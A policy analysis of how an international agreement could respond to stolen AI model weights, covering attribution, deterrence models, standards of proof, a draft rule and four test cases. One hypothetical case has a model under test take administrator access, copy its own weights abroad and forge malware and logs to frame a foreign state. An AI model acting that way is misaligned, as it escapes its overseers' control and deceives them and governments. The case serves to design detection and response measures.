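A state can sometimes excuse a breach of its obligations even if the affected state did nothing wrong. In the UN General Assembly text, Article 25 of the same articles allows this if the breach is the only way to protect "an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril" and doesn't seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed or of the international community as a whole. A state can't use this excuse if the obligation rules it out or if the state contributed to the danger.

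Suppose a gang has stolen a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen, and is about to publish it from a rented server in a country whose government isn't responding to calls. The victim's government deletes the files remotely. The host country has done nothing wrong, so Article 49 gives no right to act against it. Necessity might still justify the deletion, because the danger is grave and hours away, and losing some files on a rented machine does the host country little harm.

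A quiet theft by a state would rarely meet these conditions. The danger might be grave, but the victim would struggle to show that it was imminent. Deleting the stolen copy also wouldn't be the only way to address the danger if repairing software would reduce it enough. The accused could also argue that the victim's government had contributed by letting a developer store the weights carelessly.

Lawyers disagree about the scope of the plea of necessity. Arimatsu and Schmitt argue that it is often a more defensible basis for responding to serious cyber operations than self-defence or countermeasures, but they acknowledge that few governments or experts have discussed it. Experts are also divided over whether necessity is a right or only a temporary excuse. The Netherlands in 2019 and Germany in 2021 accepted that it can apply in cyberspace. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of how international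 law applies to cyber operations, records no agreement on whether necessity could ever justify the use of force.

The plea of necessity has also been misused. In August 1914 the German chancellor defended the invasion of neutral Belgium by telling parliament that necessity knows no law. A state that decides for itself whether it faces an emergency will tend to decide that it does, so drafters would do better to list the permitted measures in the agreement than to rely on Article 25.

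### Nuclear theft

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, adopted in 1979, already requires states to act on a theft even if they don't know who did it. Its amended Article 5, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005), doesn't mention a culprit and applies to any "theft, robbery or any other unlawful taking of nuclear material or credible threat thereof". A state must take steps to inform, "as soon as possible", other states that seem to be concerned and, where appropriate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If a state asks for help, the other parties must help recover and protect the material as far as is feasible. The amendment has been in force since 8 May 2016, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*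 (2021).

The convention requires less proof than a trigger based on confirmed theft of model weights would, since a credible threat is enough. It also requires each state to be able to search for material that is merely "missing". Staff who weigh a plant's uranium will eventually notice a shortage, but copying model weights leaves the originals in place.

Two features of the convention would transfer badly to weights. Much of the cooperation concerns getting the material back, and nobody can get weights back. The convention also excludes material that states keep for military purposes. The same exclusion in a treaty on weights would leave out models held by armed forces, which might be among the most dangerous. The convention's duty to warn is the useful part for a drafter, although it lets the victim's government decide which states are "concerned".

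### Chemical attacks in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) investigated attacks in Syria in two steps. Its Fact-Finding Mission, created in 2014, established whether chemical weapons had been used but had no mandate to name who used them. Separate investigators later named those responsible.

On 4 April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. On 29 June, 86 days later, the Fact-Finding Mission of the OPCW confirmed that sarin had been used. On 26 October, after another 119 days, a joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations named the Syrian government as responsible. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the joint body, which closed in November 2017, but the Fact-Finding Mission continued its work. If one body had been responsible for both confirming attacks and naming culprits, the veto would have ended the confirmations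 too.

In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let it identify culprits itself, and it set up a new team to do so. Naming a culprit could take years longer than confirming an attack. After a chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018, the Fact-Finding Mission reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to conclude that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. The new team blamed the Syrian air force in January 2023, almost four years later. The members did wait for a named culprit before punishing Syria. They suspended its voting rights in April 2021, after the team had attributed three earlier attacks to the Syrian air force and Syria had missed a deadline to declare its remaining weapons.

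The separation did not keep politics out of the first finding. Russia and Syria rejected the Douma report, and two former inspectors publicly disputed it. The evidence suggested that gas cylinders had fallen from a height, which pointed to whoever was flying aircraft over the town. Many people would likewise read a confirmed theft from an American developer as an accusation against China, whatever the certifier wrote. The procedure also did not restrain governments that had made up their minds. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack, long before either body had reported.

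### NATO in September 2001

Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, before seeing evidence of where they had been directed from, the members agreed that the article would apply "if it is determined that this attack was directed from abroad" (NATO, 2001).

On 2 October an American counter-terrorism official gave NATO's members a classified briefing. NATO (2001) announced afterwards that the facts pointed "conclusively to an Al-Qaida role". The members had taken 20 days to find that the condition was met.

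The condition concerned where the attack came from, so the allies could in principle have decided it was met without naming anyone. In practice, the United States proved the attack came from abroad by identifying the group behind it. The procedure also depended on the allies trusting the victim enough to accept its secret evidence, which a state accused of stealing weights would refuse to do.

Even after the confirmation, Article 5 obliged each member only to take "such action as it deems necessary". NATO's example is therefore most useful for the punitive part of a trigger, not as a reason to delay a warning. The parties could agree on the punitive consequences at once and make them conditional on a later finding about the culprit.

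### The case for naming the thief first

Suppose a country's developers are a year behind, and its spies steal the leading model. The certifier confirms the theft but can't say who did it, and the rule requires every party to pause frontier training for six months. The thief has caught up, and the pause stops the victim from pulling ahead again. Any government that expected this would have more reason to steal than it had before the rule existed.

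The thief may also be a party to the agreement. It would learn from the warning that the owner had noticed the theft, and move its copy somewhere safer. In the emergency talks, it could find out which software the others were repairing and exploit the remaining flaws before they were fixed. It could also object to every proposal while appearing cautious.

Requiring attribution would at least keep up the pressure to identify the thief. That work is slow, expensive and diplomatically unwelcome, and a government that has issued warnings and ordered repairs may feel that it has dealt with the matter. If nothing else depended on the investigation, officials might let it lapse, and thieves would then have less to fear.

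### A model of deterrence under uncertainty

The claim about deterrence is hard to judge by intuition, because a rule that changes one attacker's behaviour also changes how suspicious the others look. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this mathematically, with several possible attackers and one defender.

At most one potential attacker at a time gets an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to take it. The defender then sees imperfect evidence, so it may detect an attack that never happened, miss a real one, or blame the wrong attacker. The defender benefits from retaliating against the guilty party but is worse off if it hits an innocent one. Each potential attacker knows how good the defender's evidence is and weighs what it would gain from an attack against how much the attack would raise its risk of retaliation.

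If there are no false alarms, the probability that attacker *i* is guilty, given a particular piece of evidence, is

β*ᵢ* = *pᵢπᵢ* / Σ*ⱼ* *pⱼπⱼ*

Here *p* is how often an attacker attacks when it has the opportunity, and π is the chance that its attack would leave this evidence. If the defender loses 1 by hitting an innocent party and gains *y* by hitting the guilty one, it retaliates against *i* when *y* is greater than 1 − β*ᵢ*.

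For example, suppose two states each attack 30 per cent of the time when they can, and their attacks leave the same traces. After an attack, each has a 50 per cent chance of being the attacker. If the first state starts attacking 90 per cent of the time, its chance of being the attacker rises to 75 per cent and the second state's falls to 25 per cent. The second state now runs less risk of retaliation, so it attacks more too. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a defender can't deter its enemies one at a time. If the United States watches only China and Russia, other states can attack with less risk of being blamed, and their extra attacks make China and Russia look less suspicious.

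Better detection usually helps the defender in the model, but it can backfire if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. In one of the paper's invented examples, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. Iran then improves its detection so that it never misses an Israeli attack, but the attacks it used to miss now appear to come from Saudi Arabia.

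| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks that Iran misses | 1 in 3 | None |
| Israeli attacks that look Saudi | None | 1 in 3 |
| Iran's certainty when the evidence points to Israel | 76% | 67% |
| Iran's certainty when the evidence points to Saudi Arabia | 100% | 50% |
| How often Israel attacks when it can | 80% | 100% |
| How often Saudi Arabia attacks when it can | 50% | 100% |

Evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia no longer proves much, so Iran stops retaliating in response to it. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. Because some of those attacks look Israeli, Iran's certainty about Israel also falls below 75 per cent, and Iran stops retaliating altogether.

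A defender can also do worse by looking for conclusive evidence that most attacks don't leave. In another example, American investigators learn to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but they find it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When the code is absent, they doubt other evidence that they would previously have acted on. As a result, North Korea attacks in 33 per cent of its opportunities, up from 25 per cent.

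Baliga and colleagues chose these numbers to show what can happen, not to estimate how often it does. The model also assumes that a defender wants to retaliate once it is sure enough, but the American response to the 2015 theft of federal personnel records casts doubt on that. Most importantly for a trigger, the defender in the model can only retaliate or do nothing, so it can't repair software or warn anybody.

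### Protective measures without a name

Confirming a theft without naming a culprit avoids the problem in the Iranian example if the certifier records "theft confirmed, culprit unknown" as a separate finding. Both cases add a detected attack with no known author, but the Iranian example went wrong because the new attacks were mixed up with evidence that pointed to Saudi Arabia. A separate finding leaves the other evidence as strong as it was. One of the paper's theorems implies that such a finding, if it never arises by mistake, does not make attacks more frequent. This protection disappears if officials treat every unattributed theft as probably Chinese.

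Repairs may deter some theft even when no culprit is named, because they reduce what the thief gains. A spy agency that steals a model to find software flaws gains less if the software's makers fix those flaws within weeks. In the deterrence model, when one attacker has less to gain, all of them attack less often. But repairs don't reduce the stolen model's value for weapons research or for training a successor.

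The objection about the pause is correct, and the model strengthens it. A rule that raises one attacker's gain makes that attacker more likely to attack, and others can then attack and let suspicion fall on it. Confirming a theft therefore shouldn't be enough to trigger an automatic pause on training. The parties could still agree to a pause in the emergency talks, when they know which AI model was stolen, if they decide it is so dangerous that everyone should stop. Potential thieves would find it much harder to count on that pause, because the victim could refuse it.

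It is a real drawback that the thief may be one of the parties taking part in the response, but waiting to identify it would let it use the model for months while nobody repaired anything. The parties can also limit what the thief learns. Software makers routinely prepare a fix before they announce a flaw, and a warning can describe the model's abilities without revealing how the owner noticed the theft. If police know which server holds the only copy, the rule could let them delay the warning for a few days while they seize the server.

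The worry that officials will settle for repairs also has some support in the model. Baliga and colleagues find that giving a defender a milder weapon can weaken deterrence, because a defender who is unsure who attacked is tempted to use it instead of the stronger one. That result assumes the defender must choose one weapon, whereas governments can repair software now and impose sanctions next year. The temptation to stop after the repairs is political, and the drafters can address it by requiring the parties to continue the investigation and report on it.

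Requiring a named culprit would also exclude some of the worst cases. If a model copied itself out of its developer's control, or somebody published the weights by accident, there might be no thief to identify. If protective measures depended on attribution, an accused state could delay repairs by disputing the accusation, and a thief could delay them by convincingly framing someone else. The parties should therefore begin warnings, repairs, monitoring and talks once the certifier has confirmed the loss.

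### Punishment and the standard of proof

The argument for requiring attribution holds for sanctions, countermeasures and sabotage. Baliga and colleagues describe a misattribution in 1998, when intruders broke into American military computers through Abu Dhabi while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. Investigators blamed Iraq, and Washington sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

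Retaliating against an innocent state also weakens deterrence, because a state that expects punishment whether or not it steals has less reason to refrain. In the model, the risk of retaliation deters an attacker only to the extent that attacking increases that risk. Punishing every likely suspect after an unattributed theft would therefore do little to discourage any of them.

The parties can still commit themselves in advance. Baliga and colleagues find that every attacker attacks less often, or at least no more often, when the defender can commit to a policy beforehand, though the best policy may be to retaliate less when the evidence is ambiguous. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), an article for policymakers, they imagine the theft of American fighter jet plans in an intrusion that seems to come from China but could easily be someone else's work. They recommend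 aggressive retaliation when the origin is clear and forbearance when it isn't. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, they add that retaliating hard after every attack could escalate into a catastrophic conflict.

For a trigger, this means the parties agree on the sanctions and the standard of proof before any theft, and impose the sanctions only once the evidence against a particular state or group meets that standard. The standard should be high, because a mistake could start a conflict between nuclear powers, but it should not require certainty. If the parties accepted only a confession or an intercepted order, they would repeat the mistake in the North Korean example, and a careful thief could be fairly confident of escaping punishment.

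## Writing the trigger and trying it on four cases

The following draft rule starts protective measures once a certifier confirms a loss, and punitive measures only after investigators prove who was responsible. It adds a provisional stage for the first days, when there is evidence of a theft but not yet proof. The rule is an illustration that no government has proposed, and its numbers are only starting points for negotiation.

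### What existing plans offer

The most useful published plan for the first hours after an alarm is a domestic American one. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that AI developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency would then coordinate containment if necessary, investigate the cause, and have the power to order all relevant developers to fix the same weakness. Ortega took these steps from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms.

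Ortega defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the developer's "national security case", whether or not the event causes harm. The developer writes this case before releasing a model, as a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk. One claim might be that the model can't help someone with no security training exploit software flaws. Afterwards the developer must report any incident.

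The register of listed models could work the same way. Each entry could include claims about the weights, such as "no employee can copy the complete files alone" or "our logs would record any transfer above a gigabyte". The developer would have to report anything that weakened one of these claims, such as an unapproved copy or a log that stopped unexpectedly, before anyone knew whether a theft had happened.

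The plan needs two changes for weight theft. It covers only publicly released models, but some of the models most worth stealing are unreleased. Its 24-hour period also begins when the developer discovers an incident, which gives the developer a reason to investigate slowly. The draft rule starts the period at the first credible sign of theft.

China already has an emergency procedure that doesn't require identifying a culprit. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) suggest measures for each phase, including dedicated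 channels for disclosing incidents, restrictions on dangerous models and regular exercises.

Chinese officials have used the four phases for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health emergencies, which often have no culprit. A rule that begins with warnings and repairs would therefore look familiar to them. The rule's register and deposited hashes belong to the first phase, the provisional alert to the second, and the response to a confirmed loss to the third.

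The fourth phase is harder to apply to a theft, because one of the staff being interviewed may be the thief. Zhang and colleagues recommend "blameless" reviews, in which investigators look for failures without punishing anyone, because staff then speak more honestly. The parties could promise not to use anything an employee tells the review to discipline them for carelessness, and leave the theft itself to the police.

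### How much one sign proves

Suppose that 2 per cent of alerts come from real thefts. The certifier's office runs a test, such as comparing reads of the weight files with outgoing traffic. The test is positive in 90 per cent of thefts and in 1 per cent of other cases. (These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for tests of this kind.)

Of 10,000 alerts, 200 are thefts, and the test catches 180 of them. It also wrongly flags 98 of the other 9,800. So 180 of the 278 positive results, about 65 per cent, are real thefts. A negative result lowers the probability of theft from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, which is low enough to close the case if the logs were complete.

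Further evidence is easier to add using odds:

odds after a sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if there was a theft / chance of the sign if there wasn't)

| Evidence so far | Odds that a theft happened | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| An alert | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| A positive test | 1.84 to 1 | 65% |
| A second, independent sign that is 20 times likelier after a theft | 36.7 to 1 | 97% |
| The same second sign, if one forger could have produced both | 3.67 to 1 | 79% |

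The last row replaces the factor of 20 with a factor of 2 to account for forgery. Suppose the second sign appears after 80 per cent of thefts and in 4 per cent of false alarms that are not forged, which gives the factor of 20. If three in eight false alarms are forgeries, and the forger always plants both signs, the second sign appears in 40 per cent of all false alarms (0.375 + 0.625 × 0.04), and the factor falls to 80 divided by 40, or 2.

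The rule would also change these numbers, because a broad duty to report brings in more trivial alerts. If only 0.5 per cent of alerts were thefts, the probability of theft would be 31 per cent after a positive test and about 90 per cent after two independent signs.

### Setting the standards of proof

Lawyers usually state standards of proof in words, but they disagree about what the words mean. In 1978 the American judge Jack Weinstein asked his colleagues to attach percentages to the common phrases. Their answers ranged from 60 to 75 per cent for "clear and convincing" evidence and from 76 to 95 per cent for proof "beyond a reasonable doubt". The 79 per cent in the forgery example would have met every judge's figure for the first standard and at least one judge's figure for the second. Experts from a dozen legal traditions would probably disagree more, so the draft uses numbers.

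Numerical estimates look more precise than they are. No panel can know that a sign is 20 times more likely after a theft, and a member who wants a certain result can adjust the estimate to get it. But members who vote on whether evidence is "convincing" can also favor the result they want without anyone noticing, whereas a written estimate at least gives the others something to challenge.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If acting on a false alarm does harm *F*, and failing to act on a real theft does harm *M*, acting is better when the probability of theft is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). Preserving logs and warning a few officials does little harm. If missing a real theft would do nine times as much harm as acting on a false alarm, the threshold for a provisional alert is 10 per cent.

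The draft sets the threshold for a confirmed loss at 90 per cent, which treats a false confirmation as nine times worse than a delay in confirming a real theft. A false confirmation would set governments looking for a thief who doesn't exist. A delay is also risky, since the stolen model could be in use, but the provisional measures continue while the certifier decides, so a delay does less harm than doing nothing would.

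The threshold for attribution is 95 per cent, and it applies to the whole chain of reasoning. If investigators are 95 per cent sure that a particular contractor took the weights, and 95 per cent sure that, if it did, a government directed it, they are only about 90 per cent sure that the government was responsible. International courts are similarly strict about very serious charges. When Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide, the International Court of Justice required evidence that was "fully conclusive".

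### An illustrative rule

| | Provisional alert | Confirmed loss | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | One credible sign that a usable copy of a listed model may be outside authorised control | Removal or possession of a usable copy, with at least two independent signs | Evidence of who carried out the theft and who directed it |
| **Standard of proof** | 10% | 90% | 95% for the whole chain, with no reasonable alternative |
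| **Deadline** | The holder reports within 24 hours of the sign, and the certifier decides within another 12 | Seven days after the certifier receives the evidence, or 48 hours if the files are public | None, but a progress report every 90 days |
| **Certifier** | The duty officer of a permanent technical office | A panel of five experts, four of whom must agree | A separate board of investigators and judges |
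| **Measures** | The holder preserves its logs and restricts outgoing traffic; the owner looks for software flaws the model could exploit; governments receive a confidential notice | Warnings, repairs, a search for copies and emergency talks | Sanctions that the parties agreed beforehand |
| **End or reversal** | Lapses after 30 days; the panel may renew it twice if there is new evidence | The panel withdraws the finding if it no longer meets the standard; otherwise the measures end after a year, or once lawfully published models match the stolen one | Sanctions stop at once if the board withdraws its finding; otherwise they expire after a year unless the board renews them |

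Eight general clauses apply as well:

1. Whoever holds a listed model's weights, including a cloud host or a customer, must report a credible sign of loss even if nobody has come to harm.
2. The panel may treat two signs as independent only if somebody who controlled the owner's systems could not have faked both.
3. No party may punish another state because of a provisional alert or a confirmed loss.
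4. A confirmed loss brings the owner no money and no protection from competitors, and obliges nobody to pause training.
5. A finding of loss leaves out the culprit and the method. The panel may delay announcing it for up to three days while police seize a server or hosts block the files.
6. Nobody from the owner's country, or from a country that a party has accused, may sit on the panel or the board. No government has a veto over either.
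7. A certifier that discovers a mistake must correct it within 24 hours, and must send the correction to everyone who received the original finding.
8. Anyone who knowingly supplies false evidence pays the cost of the response.

Alerts can be renewed because one 30-day period may be too short. Fireworks discovered its first breach on 6 October 2026 and announced the loss of model data 34 days later, so a single period would have ended a few days before the announcement. If an alert lapses before it is clear whether the weights were copied, the office records access as proven and copying as undecided, and reopens the case if a suspect model appears.

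A provisional notice to governments describes what the model can do but doesn't name the model or its owner. That keeps most false alarms out of the newspapers. It also makes the notice less useful to a thief who is a party to the agreement, although a thief who had just taken a model with those abilities might guess that the notice was about it.

### Choosing the certifier

The owner of the weights knows the most about its systems but has too much at stake to certify its own loss, and its government has a similar problem. A joint body of American and Chinese officials would deadlock whenever one country accused the other, which is when the rule would matter most.

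For more than a decade, researchers have been designing independent bodies to name the culprits behind cyber attacks. *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, by Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues, compares four such proposals, from the Atlantic Council, Microsoft, RAND and a Russian think tank. Each of the proposed bodies would run into a problem after a theft of model weights.

| Proposal | Who would run the body | Problem after a theft of weights |
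|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council, 2014 | Governments | It would take only attacks that reach the legal level of "armed conflict" |
| Microsoft, 2016 | Some mix of governments, companies, academics and civil society | If it works by consensus, one state can block a finding |
| RAND, 2017 | Experts from outside government | The victim's government may hold much of the evidence, and the experts are supposed to work independently of states |
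| Russian think tank, 2018 | States, through an international court or arbitration | It would take only conflicts between governments, so somebody must first show that a government was involved |

RAND's design suits confirmation better than attribution. A panel that only decides whether a usable copy left the owner's control can work mostly from logs, traffic records and tests of the weights, and rarely needs intercepted messages. Governments also have less to fear from such a panel because it accuses nobody. The draft therefore assigns confirmation to technical experts and leaves disputes over secret intelligence to the board.

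The panel could organise its testing the way chemical weapons inspectors do. Grindal and colleagues note that the OPCW supplements its own laboratory with more than 20 certified ones in many countries. If two laboratories in different countries separately found that the weights matched, it would be harder for an accused government to dismiss the match as one country's invention.

The board would need evidence from companies as well as governments. Grindal and colleagues examined 82 suspected state-sponsored incidents from 2016 to early 2018. Private organisations (including news outlets) alone named a culprit in 48, governments alone in 15, both in 7, and nobody did in 12. Security companies sell this knowledge and would presumably expect payment.

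Funding the board is also awkward. Grindal and colleagues ask why a country would finance a body whose job is to expose that country's own spying. One answer is to charge developers an annual fee for each listed model, so that the money is collected before any case exists and no government can cut the budget during an investigation. Because the developers would then be funding the body that judges their claims, they should have no say in its spending or appointments.

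The accused state also needs a chance to reply. American charges against foreign hackers usually go through a grand jury, which meets in private and doesn't hear the accused's side. Grindal and colleagues warn that this can make an accusation less credible abroad. Under the draft, the board would give the accused state a summary of the evidence and 30 days to answer it. The board could examine secret intelligence but could not rely on it alone, because the other parties would then be imposing sanctions on one government's word. This rule will sometimes protect a guilty state when the only evidence against it is secret, such as intercepted messages.

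### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed on a communication channel that could carry the first notice. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), they held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of a round of trade talks. Days later, after Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but uses "AI" instead of "SI". Neither sentence defines an incident or mentions stolen weights.

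Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks for the United States. He said in a November speech that the two countries were still setting up the channel and expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Azerbaijani news agency Report, citing the official text, adds that each country would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models.

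Under that wording, an American developer's loss of its weights could count, because the model is American. China would have no clear reason to use the channel if its police found a stolen American model on a server in Shanghai, even though the discovery might be the best evidence available. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Nothing published so far obliges either side to send a warning or act on one.

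The two sides set the next dialogue for 27 November, according to *United Daily News*, a Taiwanese newspaper. A Caixin column on 24 November still described it as due that month. Nobody appears to have published an account of the session, so it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi did meet in China that month. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

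A spoken understanding like that one would be a poor basis for a trigger, since each side could later remember it differently. The channel would be good enough for provisional notices, which commit nobody to anything. Because it is part of the trade talks, its officials are senior and meet regularly, but they also bargain over tariffs, and Beijing might take a warning about stolen weights as an opening move in the next round.

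### A silent theft by a state

A foreign intelligence service has access to systems at the company that hosts an unreleased American model. The service sends out the model's one terabyte of weights at 1 megabit a second, which takes 93 days. The host discovers the transfer a week after it finishes, during a quarterly check of traffic totals.

Clause 1 requires the host to report within 24 hours. The office compares the transfer with the storage logs, gets a positive result and opens a provisional alert at about 65 per cent. Nine days later, police obtain the disk of a rented server that had relayed the data. The disk holds leftover fragments that match hashes the owner deposited for parts of its model.

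The fragments count as an independent sign because an intruder could have forged the log entries but would have had to take the real weights to put them on an outside machine. The panel puts the probability of theft at 97 per cent and confirms the loss. Warnings and repairs begin about two weeks after the host noticed the transfer.

Investigators can trace the theft only as far as a relay server, which somebody had rented with a stolen credit card. An allied government tells the board that it has intercepted an order to take the model, but will not let anyone see the order. The board thinks one particular state is probably responsible, but can't reach 95 per cent confidence.

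The error is that a guilty state goes unpunished. If it is a party to the agreement, it also receives the warning and takes part in the talks. Clause 5 limits what that state learns, because the finding doesn't reveal how the host noticed the transfer. The progress reports every 90 days keep the investigation open in case a witness comes forward.

None of the clauses would help against more careful spies. If they had bribed a technician to smuggle out a drive, and the logs showed only ordinary reads, there might have been nothing to report, and the rule would never have taken effect.

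### An insider's copy posted online

An engineer with read access to the weights copies them to a drive, resigns and posts them as a torrent. Two laboratories in different countries download the files, and the hashes match the ones on the register. The panel confirms the loss within 48 hours, so the provisional stage lasts two days at most.

For governments, this case also ends at confirmed loss. The police identify the engineer within a week, and an ordinary court can try him. The board looks for evidence that a state paid him and finds none.

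The quick confirmation has a drawback. People post many files online that they claim are leaked models, and everyone would know from an official finding that this one is real. The three-day delay in clause 5 gives hosting companies time to block the files before the announcement, which would slow the spread but not stop it.

If the company claimed it had always planned to publish the model, the panel would ask for a written authorisation dated before the torrent appeared. Newspapers might point out that the engineer was born in China, and politicians might demand sanctions, but Clause 3 bars the parties from imposing them unless the board finds that a state was responsible.

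This case also shows why the table includes the word "lawfully". The protective measures end once lawfully published models match the stolen one. Without that word, a thief could end the measures on the first day, when repairs are most urgent, by publishing the stolen model. The comparison should also leave out models that others have built from the leaked weights.

### A model that copies itself and frames a state

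A model being tested in a developer's research network gains administrator access and copies its own weights to rented servers abroad. It then installs malware that a known foreign hacking group has used, schedules the malware to run during office hours in the group's country, and edits the logs so that the malware appears to have read the weight files.

The developer's staff find the malware and report a theft by a foreign government. The log test is positive. Clause 2 applies to the malware, even though it looks like a strong second sign, because whoever controlled the developer's systems could have faked both the malware and the logs. The panel gives the malware a factor of 2 and gets 79 per cent, so the alert stays provisional.

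Eleven days later, a cloud company finds a customer running files with the same hash as the listed model. This sign comes from outside the developer's systems. If it too is 20 times more likely after a real loss than without one, the probability of a real loss rises to about 99 per cent, and the panel confirms the loss.

The model's forgery has achieved little so far because the finding doesn't name a culprit. The main danger is that governments will punish the framed state anyway because of the malware. Clause 3 forbids the parties to do this, and the board has to rule out every reasonable alternative, including the developer's own model, before it names a culprit. Log copies stored outside the research network could show that the first unusual reads came before the malware arrived. The case stops at attribution with no state named, though the board might eventually find the developer responsible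 for failing to control its model.

The search for copies matters more here than in the other cases, because each copy could make more copies. Zhang and colleagues recommend that governments and computing companies jointly watch for AI systems replicating themselves and cut off the hardware those systems use. Some groundwork exists for cooperating with China on this. In April 2026, three American researchers showed audiences in Shanghai and Beijing a method for spotting early warning signs of such a loss of control (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026, *Ahead of Beijing*).

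The case also shows a gap in the draft. The panel will probably use AI to read the logs, and the obvious choice is the developer's own system, which may be the escaped model or one closely related to it. Drafters should add a clause requiring the panel to use another developer's system, on machines that the owner's network can't reach.

### A theft staged by the supposed victim

A developer has fallen behind a foreign competitor and needs an explanation to give its investors. It rents a server in the competitor's country through a shell company, sends its own weights there, and reports a theft the same day. Its logs are complete because most of the events they record really happened.

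The log test is positive. The police obtain the server's disk, and the weights on it match the register. The panel arrives at the same 97 per cent as in the silent theft and confirms the loss. The panel is wrong, because the developer still controls the server and can delete the copy, so the weights never left authorised control.

Clause 2 doesn't cover this because it guards against faked signs, and these signs are genuine. Only the owner can put real weights on a foreign server without committing a theft.

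The board exposes the fraud during attribution by tracing the payments for the server to the shell company and then to the developer. The panel then withdraws its finding. This could take months, and the foreign competitor would be under suspicion throughout.

Clause 4 limits what the developer gains in the meantime. It gets no money or protection under the rule, and its competitors keep training, though sympathetic investors may still believe the story. Clause 3 protects the competitor's country from sanctions by the other parties. Once the theft is found to be invented, clause 7 requires a correction to be sent to every government that received the finding, and clause 8 makes the developer pay. The repairs are still useful because the software flaws were real. If somebody had broken into the badly protected rented server before the police got there, a real theft would have occurred.

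The 97 per cent figure was too high because the calculation ignored staging. Suppose again that the second sign appears after 80 per cent of thefts and 4 per cent of honest false alarms, but always appears when the owner stages a theft. If one in ten false alarms were staged, the probability would fall to about 92 per cent, which still meets the standard. If one in five were staged, it would fall to 86 per cent, and the panel could not confirm the theft. A panel that has already caught one owner staging a theft should therefore ask who paid for the receiving server before it confirms another theft.
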